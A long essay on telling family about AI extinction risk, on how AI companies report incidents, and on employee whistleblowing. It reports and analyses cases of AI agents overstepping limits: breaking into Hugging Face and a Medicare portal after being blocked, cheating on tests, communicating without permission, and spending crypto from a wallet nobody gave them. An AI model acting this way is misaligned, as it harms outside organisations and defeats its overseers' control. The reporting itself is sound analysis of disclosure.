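At Sunday lunch, the tester's brother Tom says that he and his wife have found a house. "I wouldn't take on a thirty-year mortgage," she tells him. "We'll probably all be dead before you've paid it off." Tom laughs. "You wouldn't laugh if you'd seen what I saw on Tuesday," she says. Their mother asks what she saw. "I can't tell you," the tester says. After a silence, she turns back to Tom. "You're good with numbers. You should leave the bank and come and work on this. I'll send you some podcasts." Tom says she sent him some at Christmas, and his seven-year-old daughter asks whether the dog will die too.

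The tester puts the risk at one in ten over the next decade, so "probably" isn't her own view. The remark about Tuesday is worse because it reveals that something has happened, which may already break her agreement with her employer, but gives her family no way to judge how bad it was. Her mother will now imagine the worst. If the tester can't explain what she saw, she should leave it out and give the reasons she can share.

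Jokes about the risk can work like hints. In *Happy Thanksgiving*, Twyman quotes David Africa, a researcher who told his friends and family that there is a good chance everyone dies from AI within about five years. Africa also admitted that he jokes about it a lot in casual conversation. Relatives who have heard the jokes for a year may not realize when he is being serious.

Tom came to lunch to talk about a house, and his sister suggested he change careers. An insider can tell whether she is informing someone or recruiting him by asking herself whether she would be content if he understood her fully and did nothing. Even careful letters can slide into recruiting. Rosenfeld told his family that people without technical training had switched into AI work quickly, and the published version of his letter added links for changing careers and donating money. Those links suit strangers who have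 gone looking for them, but a brother who hears the same suggestions from his sister may feel that his answer will affect how much she respects him.

Repeating the warning is a related mistake. Tom has already heard it, and hearing it again without new evidence mostly teaches him to avoid his sister. She could bring it up again if her estimate changes a lot or if he is about to make a decision that depends on it, and otherwise wait for him to ask.

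She rings him the following week. "I'm sorry about lunch. Have you got half an hour? It's about my work, and it isn't cheerful." He says he has. She asks what he makes of the news about AI, and he says it's mostly companies showing off. "Some of it is," she says. "Do you want to know what I think, or shall we leave it?" "Go on, then, but give me the short version."

"I think there's about a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years. A lot of people who know the subject think that's much too high." She waits. After a while, Tom asks how long she has thought this, and she says about two years. "That sounds horrible," he says, and she agrees. He asks whether they should give up on the house. "No. If you'd want it in a world where I'm wrong, buy it. But I'm less sure than you are that the bank will still need you in five years, so I'd make sure you could manage on one salary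 for a while." He says he'll think about it, and asks her not to bring it up in front of his daughter. She promises, and they agree to talk again after Easter unless he wants to sooner.

Tom still thinks the danger is exaggerated. But he knows what his sister believes, and he has advice about the mortgage that makes sense even if she is wrong about extinction.

### Partners

Telling a partner takes several conversations, because the couple's decisions come up one at a time. It may help to set aside an hour a month to talk about AI and to keep the subject out of most other evenings. In the first conversation, the tester can explain which questions she will never be able to answer, so that her partner doesn't later take her silence as a sign of danger.

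Having children is usually the hardest subject. Suppose a woman is 38 and thinks there is an even chance of catastrophe by 2030. She might suggest waiting until then to see what happens, but she will be 42 and may no longer be able to conceive, so waiting could amount to deciding against a child. Her partner may put the risk at 1%. They can disagree about the number for years, but he needs to know early that she has doubts about having a child, while he can still decide what to do.

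Friends who advise someone worried about AI on whether to have children should first say how likely they think a catastrophe is. "Have the baby anyway" means something different coming from a person who shares the fear than from one who thinks there is nothing to fear. Readers of *Mourning a life without AI*, an earlier essay by Jurkovic, argued about whether the prospect of superhuman AI was a reason not to start a family. One of them turned out to be very sceptical of the main arguments for catastrophe, and another complained that the sceptic should have said so first.

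### An ageing parent

A parent of 75 may worry less about her own death than about her daughter's state of mind. Twyman, an older father, writes that messages from young researchers he has never met left him feeling haunted. He wants to live to argue over the name of a grandchild. The researchers' mood reminds him of how he felt at his own father's deathbed. A mother who gets such a message from her own child will first want to know whether the child is all right, so the tester should begin with that.

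She can also ask her mother what it was like to live an ordinary life under a threat she couldn't control. Someone born in 1951 was eleven during the Cuban missile crisis and grew up with drills for nuclear war, so her answer may be useful. The threat from AI may be larger, but the practical problem of getting through the day is much the same.

Her mother can take at least one precaution today. Criminals can use AI to copy a relative's voice and phone to ask for money, so the family can agree on a password that a real relative would know. Her mother should not rewrite her will, cancel an operation or give away her savings because of a forecast. If she proposes any of these, the tester should try to talk her out of it, at least until they have both spoken to someone who disagrees with the forecast.

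### A sceptical friend

A sceptical friend may doubt the people giving the warnings more than the warnings themselves. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, describes a billionaire campaign to profit from panic, and notes that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. The tester can concede that AI companies profit when people believe their products are immensely powerful, and that six weeks is a short time. She can then say what she would believe if no company had issued a warning. She should also disclose, before her friend raises it, that one of these companies pays her, and mention any shares she owns in it.

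The other common way this conversation fails is by turning into an argument about methods. In Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, a man asks how the CIA could possibly kill him. When he is told that an agent could shoot him in the chest, he says he will wear a bulletproof vest, and they end up discussing the quality of vests. The tester can give one example and then ask more generally whether her friend would expect us to win if something much cleverer than us wanted us gone. If he says yes, or that nothing like that will ever exist, she has found where they actually disagree.

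An AI worker and a sceptical friend who enjoy arguing can bet on whether AI will cause human extinction. The sceptic has to pay first, because the worker couldn't collect her winnings if everyone were dead. He gives her $100 now, and she pays him back a larger sum in ten years if they are both still alive. If she puts the chance of extinction in that time at 10% and ignores interest, she breaks even by promising about $111, since 0.9 × 111 is roughly 100. At 50%, she could promise $200. A friend may be relieved to hear that she would promise only $111, because it shows that she is far from certain of extinction.

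### Children

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz considers whether parents should tell their children that they may not live to grow up. He says he would not hide the danger from his own children, any more than he would hide the risk of nuclear war. But he thinks that bringing it up and dwelling on it would distress them to no purpose, and that children should get to enjoy being children.

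Completely hiding a serious worry from children can backfire, because they notice that something is wrong. In a small 1985 study, Eliyahu Rosenheim and Rivka Reicher found that children who knew about a parent's terminal illness were less anxious than children whose families had not told them. The researchers didn't assign families at random, so calmer families may simply have been more open. An illness at home is also much harder to hide than an opinion about AI. The study supports answering a child who asks, but gives little reason to explain superintelligence to a six-year-old who hasn't asked.

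When a young child asks "Are the robots going to kill us?", a parent can begin by finding out what prompted the question, which may have come from a cartoon. An honest answer could be, "Some grown-ups worry about that, and I'm one of them. Lots of people are working to make it safe. I don't think anything bad is going to happen tonight, and it isn't your job to fix it." If the parent instead promises that nothing bad will ever happen, the child may find the parent's real opinion online a few years later.

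Some evidence supports the part about whose job it is. In 2012 the psychologist Maria Ojala studied how 293 Swedish twelve-year-olds coped with climate change. Those who focused on what they could do to solve the problem tended to feel worse in general. Those who also found reasons for hope, for instance by trusting scientists or remembering that people had become more aware of the problem, tended to feel better. These are correlations, and children who are already worried may be more likely to look for things to do. Even so, a parent who wants to give a frightened child a task should probably also give her reasons for hope.

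Teenagers will already have views, and some will know more about the latest models than their parents. Reassurance that sounds like dismissal may make things worse. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change. Those who thought their governments were failing them were more distressed. A teenager may feel better knowing that her mother takes AI seriously and is doing something about it. She will also want to know whether her exams are still worth the effort. They are, because she will need the results in most of the scenarios in which she survives.

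### Plans that survive being wrong

In *Mourning a life without AI*, Jurkovic writes that he will probably never replace his only pair of winter boots, because he lives somewhere warm and expects the world as we know it to last no more than about a decade. He can still buy boots if he is wrong, but a person who gives up a degree, a pension or the chance of a family because of the same forecast may not be able to get it back.

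Mowshowitz takes the danger very seriously, but he advises worried readers to keep planning for a normal life, because they may well get one and because people who abandon normal life tend to become less happy and less useful. He warns against running up debts or closing off future options in the expectation that nobody will survive to face the consequences. He thinks it still makes sense to have children, except for a tiny number of people in a unique position to help, because he would rather exist for a short time than never exist.

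Someone who thinks that dying at four is a terrible harm to a child may reasonably give it more weight than Mowshowitz does in that last argument, and no forecast can settle the question. His advice about money is easier to defend. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she won't live to spend her pension. That halves the expected value of each dollar she saves, but if her employer matches her contributions, the match makes up for the loss. At a 10% risk, she has little reason to change how much she saves.

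When a relative asks an insider what he should do, she can suggest choices that are easy to reverse, such as taking a long-postponed trip or visiting a grandparent more often, because they require very little confidence in the forecast. If she urges him to sell a house, leave a degree or call off a pregnancy, she is asking him to make a major life decision based on her judgment, and he will bear most of the loss if she is wrong. She can say what she would do in his place, but she should also tell him how much of that depends on her estimate of the risk and name someone sensible who disagrees.

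Mowshowitz seems to follow his own advice, up to a point. In *AI #196*, at Thanksgiving 2026, he gave thanks for his wife and family, without whom he doubted he could do his work, and for having finally taken a real holiday. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis while he was away, and he wondered whether he would ever dare to take another holiday.

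## How a company reports risks and accidents to the public

People who read a company's account of an accident depend on what the company chose, or was required, to write down. Frontier developers report risks and accidents mainly in system cards, safety frameworks, incident reports and, if they raise money from the public, SEC filings.

### System cards

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the languages the model handles and its intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise how it assessed catastrophic risks, what it found and how outsiders were involved. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says a company may put all this in its system card. System cards are long and technical, so most people learn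 what is in them only from journalists and researchers.

The duty to publish a report starts when a company releases a model, so it doesn't cover models the company keeps for its own use. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Companies cover such models in quarterly risk summaries, which they send to the state in confidence. A card also describes a model as it behaved in testing. If the model does something alarming three months after release, the card won't include it unless the company adds it.

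### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published plan for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, follow it and review it every year. According to Brookings, the framework must describe how the company makes decisions about risk, uses independent assessments, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. Frameworks are most useful to regulators and employees, because the state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

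Most of the promises in AI companies' safety frameworks are too vague for a company to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

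Most of the twelve companies said almost nothing about how they would look for dangers nobody had thought of yet. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure it. Many wrote that they "may consider" steps as serious as pausing development. Seven scored zero for internal audit. Some had weakened their promises in later versions without a clear reason.

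The scores measure documents, so a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. SaferAI did the scoring with a benchmark from an earlier proposal whose lead author works there, and another organisation might have weighted the criteria differently. Some frameworks have also changed since then. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a new one in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. Even so, if a company promises only that it "may consider" something, no regulator can show that it broke the promise.

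### Who receives an incident report

After an accident, the law mostly requires companies to tell officials.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025 |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it | Large developers publish it | Signatories give it to the EU's AI Office |
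| Deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | State officials | The AI Office and national authorities |

An incident report in California must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the act on CounselStack. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, says officials may share the report with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Another firm, Fisher Phillips, says the public will get anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027. A business choosing between two AI suppliers could not tell from such a summary which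 one had the accident.

Officials can read details in these reports that would be unsafe to publish, but people outside government can't tell whether officials acted on them.

The definition of an incident leaves a larger gap. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from tampering with a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and that the state senator who wrote the law, Scott Wiener, thinks that was a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked for a wider law that would require companies to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get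 past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Europe's code of practice has a similar gap. OpenAI has signed the code, but the takeover of the German wiki doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a site that almost nobody used, and nobody could identify a serious breach or measurable harm. Most people would probably still want to know that a company's agents had been meeting there.

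### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

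OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers to 11 July. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, staff connected it to the break-in the next day, and on 21 July the company told Hugging Face and the public. These dates conflict with Martin's report that OpenAI heard about the break-in from Hugging Face weeks after it happened.

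OpenAI told the public one day after making the connection, which is fast. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary, identified one of the models, and admitted that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse dangerous requests for the test. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail about how the hack happened. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

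The full technical report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first notice. OpenAI traced the break-in to agents that cheated on tests, kept going when a task looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. It also admitted that one of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, but that the people who handled a related fault in early July didn't grasp what this meant.

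Outsiders checked much of this. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its account of what the agents had done. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. In September, Senator Josh Hawley nevertheless wrote that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and sent the company 16 questions, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

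Early statements can also reassure people too much. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that its review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large. Within about two weeks, the same review had found a break-in at a government website. OpenAI's statement may still be true, but readers could easily have concluded from it that there was little else to find.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, and the portal had blocked its access to some information. It reached internal file names and unpublished aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent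 hacks Medicare web portal*).

The government later released almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages about the breach. Most of the dates below come from those documents, as described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
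| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

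The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI didn't know about it for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. The Australian government had OpenAI's e-mail for the last 14 days. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 15 August. The e-mail to Services Australia came 14 days after the California deadline and 26 days after the New York one. These deadlines are only for comparison, because neither law applied. New York's had not taken effect, and the breach caused none of the harms that California's covers. Both laws also set deadlines for telling state officials, not the victim, and neither would have shortened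 the first 54 days.

OpenAI said it didn't notify the agency sooner after discovering the breach because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It had found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs, so it presumably had many possible incidents to check. But it didn't need to finish checking before it warned the agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, conceded this at the inquiry, saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that he also promised to immediately notify anyone affected in future.

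OpenAI also sent the notice to the wrong address, one where members of the public report security flaws. The e-mail arrived at 2.42 in the morning and went unread for almost 36 hours. Its opening line, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, announced a "security vulnerability" in the Medicare service. A busy official could have mistaken this report of a break-in by OpenAI's own agent for a tip about the agency's software. The government wasn't confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, according to WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

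### The nineteen published cases

On 16 September, while Australian officials were still working out what had happened, OpenAI published six other cases and a procedure for reporting more. Any employee can now flag a possible case of misalignment, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to tell the public. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within twelve. It set no deadline for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Hugging Face break-in would have counted as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach, which also affected an outside organisation, probably would have too, so the procedure sets no deadline for the accidents that people most need to hear about.

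The procedure is an improvement even without a deadline for complex cases. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered one of the September cases on 9 August, one on 9 July and at least three on 25 May. It published them 38, 69 and 114 days later. OpenAI now says it will publish a case even if it hasn't fully fixed the problem.

Forlini reports that the latest four of the 19 cases published by mid-October dated from June, and that OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. In one case, which OpenAI rated critical, a model took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website, which OpenAI didn't name, after the site had refused it access. The model had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether taking the data was ethical. In another case, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given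 it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

Readers can't tell from the 19 cases how often models misbehave. OpenAI warns against using the cases to estimate this, and it chooses them partly for novelty. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) says that the company prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. By that standard, the hundredth break-in of a familiar kind might not qualify for a report, even though a hundred break-ins are more serious than one. Publishing the number of incidents alongside the number of runs searched would help readers judge how common they are.

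Readers also can't use the total to rank companies, because OpenAI searched billions of runs and a company that searched fewer would find fewer incidents. In July Anthropic reported that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed similar incidents months after they happened.

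OpenAI also tended to disclose incidents fastest when someone else had already made them public. Hugging Face had already announced the July break-in. Outside researchers exposed the wiki takeover by rebuilding deleted pages from the site's edit history, SiliconANGLE reports, and OpenAI acknowledged it the next day. Nobody outside the company had noticed the Medicare breach, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell even the victim. The cases differ in other ways, including how serious they were, so this doesn't prove that outside exposure led OpenAI to disclose sooner, but it is a good reason to give outsiders the means to find incidents themselves.

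### Securities filings

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe in SEC filings the risks that would matter to an investor. They therefore have to include a risk of harm to other people in these filings only if it could also cost the company money. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how much companies' filings leave out. They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the systems involved. They had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents. They sorted incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk and checked whether each company had ever warned of the type of harm that then occurred.

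In half of the cases, the company had not warned investors about the kind of harm involved. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as damage to news and elections. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the kind of harm involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not about the kind involved when changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Companies also rarely updated their warnings. Only 1% of incidents led to a revision that mentioned the incident, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

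Language models did most of the sorting, though they agreed closely with a human checker. The share of incidents that companies had failed to warn of depends on how finely the risks are divided. With 24 categories, companies had warned of half the incidents, though some of those warnings were very general sentences about AI. With seven broad categories, they had failed to warn of 42%. That figure would fall to 26% if any mention of harm from AI counted as a warning. The disclosure rule protects investors, so companies can legally leave out harms to other people.

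A wider search of company documents found similar gaps. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 documents, including annual reports and AI policies, from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. Of the largest 100, 32% did not acknowledge any AI risk. They estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 did not, give or take about eight points. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample leaves out unlisted developers, including some that talk most about misalignment. Companies may also be managing risks they don't mention.

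Some evidence from other industries suggests that companies behave better when they have to publish data on the harm they cause. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Saeri and colleagues cite another in which British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8%, relative to European competitors, once they had to report them. These reports are easy to compare because companies count injuries and tonnes of carbon dioxide in much the same way, whereas AI companies would first have to agree on what to count.

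### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic has warned investors of existential risk from AI. This is an odd warning to give investors, because extinction would make every company's shares worthless, so they couldn't protect themselves by investing elsewhere. The warning is more useful to them for lesser catastrophes, which could ruin one company through lawsuits or new laws without ruining others.

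The warning is still useful evidence for the public. Talk of extinction may help to advertise AI products, but a company seeking investment has good reason not to exaggerate the chance that it will contribute to human extinction. It can also face legal consequences for misleading investors. On the other hand, lawyers tend to include every conceivable danger, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk they were warned about. A warning included for that reason isn't strong evidence that the company's leaders are very worried about the risk.

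A warning to investors is a poor way to inform the public. A plumber is unlikely to read a securities filing. If he did, he would find existential risk listed among dozens of other risks, such as competition and lawsuits, and a company doesn't have to state how likely it thinks any of them is. He most needs the evidence behind the warning, such as test results and incidents, and an account of what the company would do if the danger grew. An investor who dislikes the risk can decline to buy the shares, while the plumber bears the risk either way and gets none of the profit. A company that has told investors about existential risk should publish the same warning, with its reasons, where other people will see it.

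### When a delay is justified

Companies have good reasons to wait before publishing some facts. Software flaws may need repair first, and in July OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about the flaws its agents had used. Early accounts are often wrong, and a false alarm may frighten people needlessly. Police may want time to investigate, and the victim may want to tell its customers first.

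These are mostly reasons to delay telling the public. They seldom justify keeping an incident from the victim, who usually has to make the repair. In the Medicare case, security was a reason for OpenAI not to delay, because the flaw stayed open for at least 34 days after the company had recorded the breach, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Services Australia took the portal offline five days after the e-mail arrived.

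A company can also report that an incident happened before it explains why, as OpenAI did in July. It could tell the victim the same day and officials within a few days. It could give the public a short notice once the victim has closed the security hole, or by a fixed date if that takes too long, and a full report when the investigation ends. Without a fixed date, the company could put off the notice by continuing to investigate. Any deadline should also run from the day the company first had good reason to suspect an incident, because otherwise it could postpone the deadline by taking longer to check.

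### A checklist for judging a report

A reader with no technical training can judge a company's report of an accident by looking for six things:

1. When the company knew. The report should give the dates of the accident, the first sign of it and the moment when someone understood the sign. OpenAI's August report on Hugging Face has all three, and even includes the warning that staff missed in May.
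2. When it told people. The victim, officials and the public should each have a date. A report that gives only the month of the accident hides the delay.
3. What harm it caused. "We found no evidence that the agent saw patient records" is weaker than "the portal held no patient records", and the reader should check which of these the company is claiming. The list may also grow. OpenAI later added a New South Wales fire-history service to the Australian websites that its models had misused.
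4. What caused it. "The model behaved unexpectedly" explains nothing. In the hospital data case, OpenAI disclosed that the automated grader, another model that marks the agent's work, had not consistently flagged the behaviour as a problem. That is a useful answer, because a model that gets good marks for breaking in may do it again.
5. What the company withheld, and why. SB 53 lets a company black out parts of the documents it must publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but requires it to describe what kind of material it removed and give its reasons, as far as it safely can. Readers can expect the same of a voluntary report. OpenAI could have a good reason not to name the website with the hospital data, such as an unrepaired flaw, but in that case it should say so and name the site later.
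6. Who checked. The best answer names an outside organisation that saw the raw records and could publish its findings without the company's approval. The reader should also find out who paid for the work and what the company kept from the investigators.

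## How an employee warns the public

A company's report on an escaped model might omit that an alarm failed. A tester who knows about the failure could correct the report in a post online, but a few colleagues or officials could do more about the alarm than the public could, and telling most of them would be safer for her.

### From colleagues to an open statement

The signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepted that an employee with a good alternative should not begin with the public. They wanted companies to offer an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent body of experts, and agreed that staff should try it first once it existed. Until then, they argued, employees should stay free to tell the public. These are the usual steps, from the least public to the most:

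| Whom she tells | What it can achieve | What it costs her | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | They may find her mistake, or join her complaint | Little, though one of them may tell her manager | They agree with her but can't fix the problem |
| Management | A repair, or a delayed release | Managers will suspect her if the story later leaks | Her deadline passes without a repair or a good reason |
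| The board | Directors can overrule managers | She has gone over her manager's head | The directors don't answer, or don't address her evidence |
| A regulator | An investigation, an order or a fine | Legal fees and perhaps months of waiting | The regulator lacks the power to act, or the danger is growing faster than the case |
| A journalist | A checked account that the company has to answer | Weak legal protection, and no control over the wording | Nobody will publish without material that she can't lawfully give |
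| Everyone, in an open statement | A large audience, and an opening for others to speak | Probably her job, and perhaps her career in AI | There is nobody left to tell |

An employee should put each concern in writing and give a date by which she expects an answer. Without a deadline, her employer could spend a year saying it is looking into the concern.

Employees can also suffer for raising concerns inside a company. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, says he complained repeatedly to his supervisors about the safety of its Grok chatbot. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), his lawsuit alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned safety presentation to its leaders. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said OpenAI fired him in 2024 partly because he sent board members a memo about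 its weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

Employees can also warn legislators, some of whom will listen in private. Before a hearing on AI in October 2026, New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", Chen reports in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026). A council can also make companies answer questions, though it can't inspect their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people to the hearing after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

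A journalist who promises to protect a source promises only to keep her name out of the story. If only four people knew about the alarm, her managers may still be able to identify her. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, an anonymous guide for people in conflict with AI companies, advises sources to agree in writing with the journalist on how the story will describe them.

She can skip steps if people could get hurt within days, or if the next person on the list is the one she is accusing. The order is better suited to a problem a manager can fix, such as a broken alarm, than to a belief that the whole industry is moving too fast. No manager or regulator can resolve that concern, so an employee who has it may reasonably reach the public stage quickly.

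### The Right to Warn letter

The thirteen people who signed the letter in June 2024 asked companies for four things:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation against critics through equity they have already earned.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture in which staff can raise concerns about risk openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
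4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names. Six of those had left the companies they were writing about, and the seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The eminent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

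The letter contained no new facts about any AI system. Its main contribution was to point out that whistleblower laws did little to protect staff worried about dangers that involved no illegal activity. In reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said its staff already had an anonymous hotline.

Companies and legislators have since partly met some of these requests. OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from its non-disparagement agreements shortly before the letter. California now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, although reports don't have to go to an independent organisation. Anthropic seems to have gone furthest in allowing open criticism, and several of its serving researchers publicly agreed in September 2026 that their work might kill everyone. The fourth request has made the least progress, as neither California's law nor the proposed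 federal one would protect an employee who took confidential facts to a newspaper. The letter may have helped with the rest, but the row over OpenAI's contracts was already putting pressure on companies.

### The petition of July 2026

The next large group of insiders spoke out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Employees of several AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Some of the signatories were company leaders, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

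The signatories asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. They wanted governments to have the means to buy time if AI began improving itself faster than people could understand or control, as Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

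According to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, the signatories wrote that the leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. This was the petition's main evidence, and they gave no measurements to support it. Outsiders had heard such claims before, but rarely from chief scientists and hundreds of their staff together.

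Anthropic endorsed the petition the same day. Google made a general statement about developing AI safely. OpenAI responded that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign but told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording.

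On 28 August, one month after its chief scientist signed the petition, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This didn't contradict the petition, which had asked governments to prepare but hadn't asked companies to stop. Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, wrote in a comment beside his name that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally, so everyone had to coordinate.

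### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British engineer, was one of the 533 signatories from Anthropic. Hardly anyone noticed his name at the time. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he announced on X that he was leaving the company, and within two days his posts had drawn more than 150 million views.

Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to behave responsibly (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns*, 2026).

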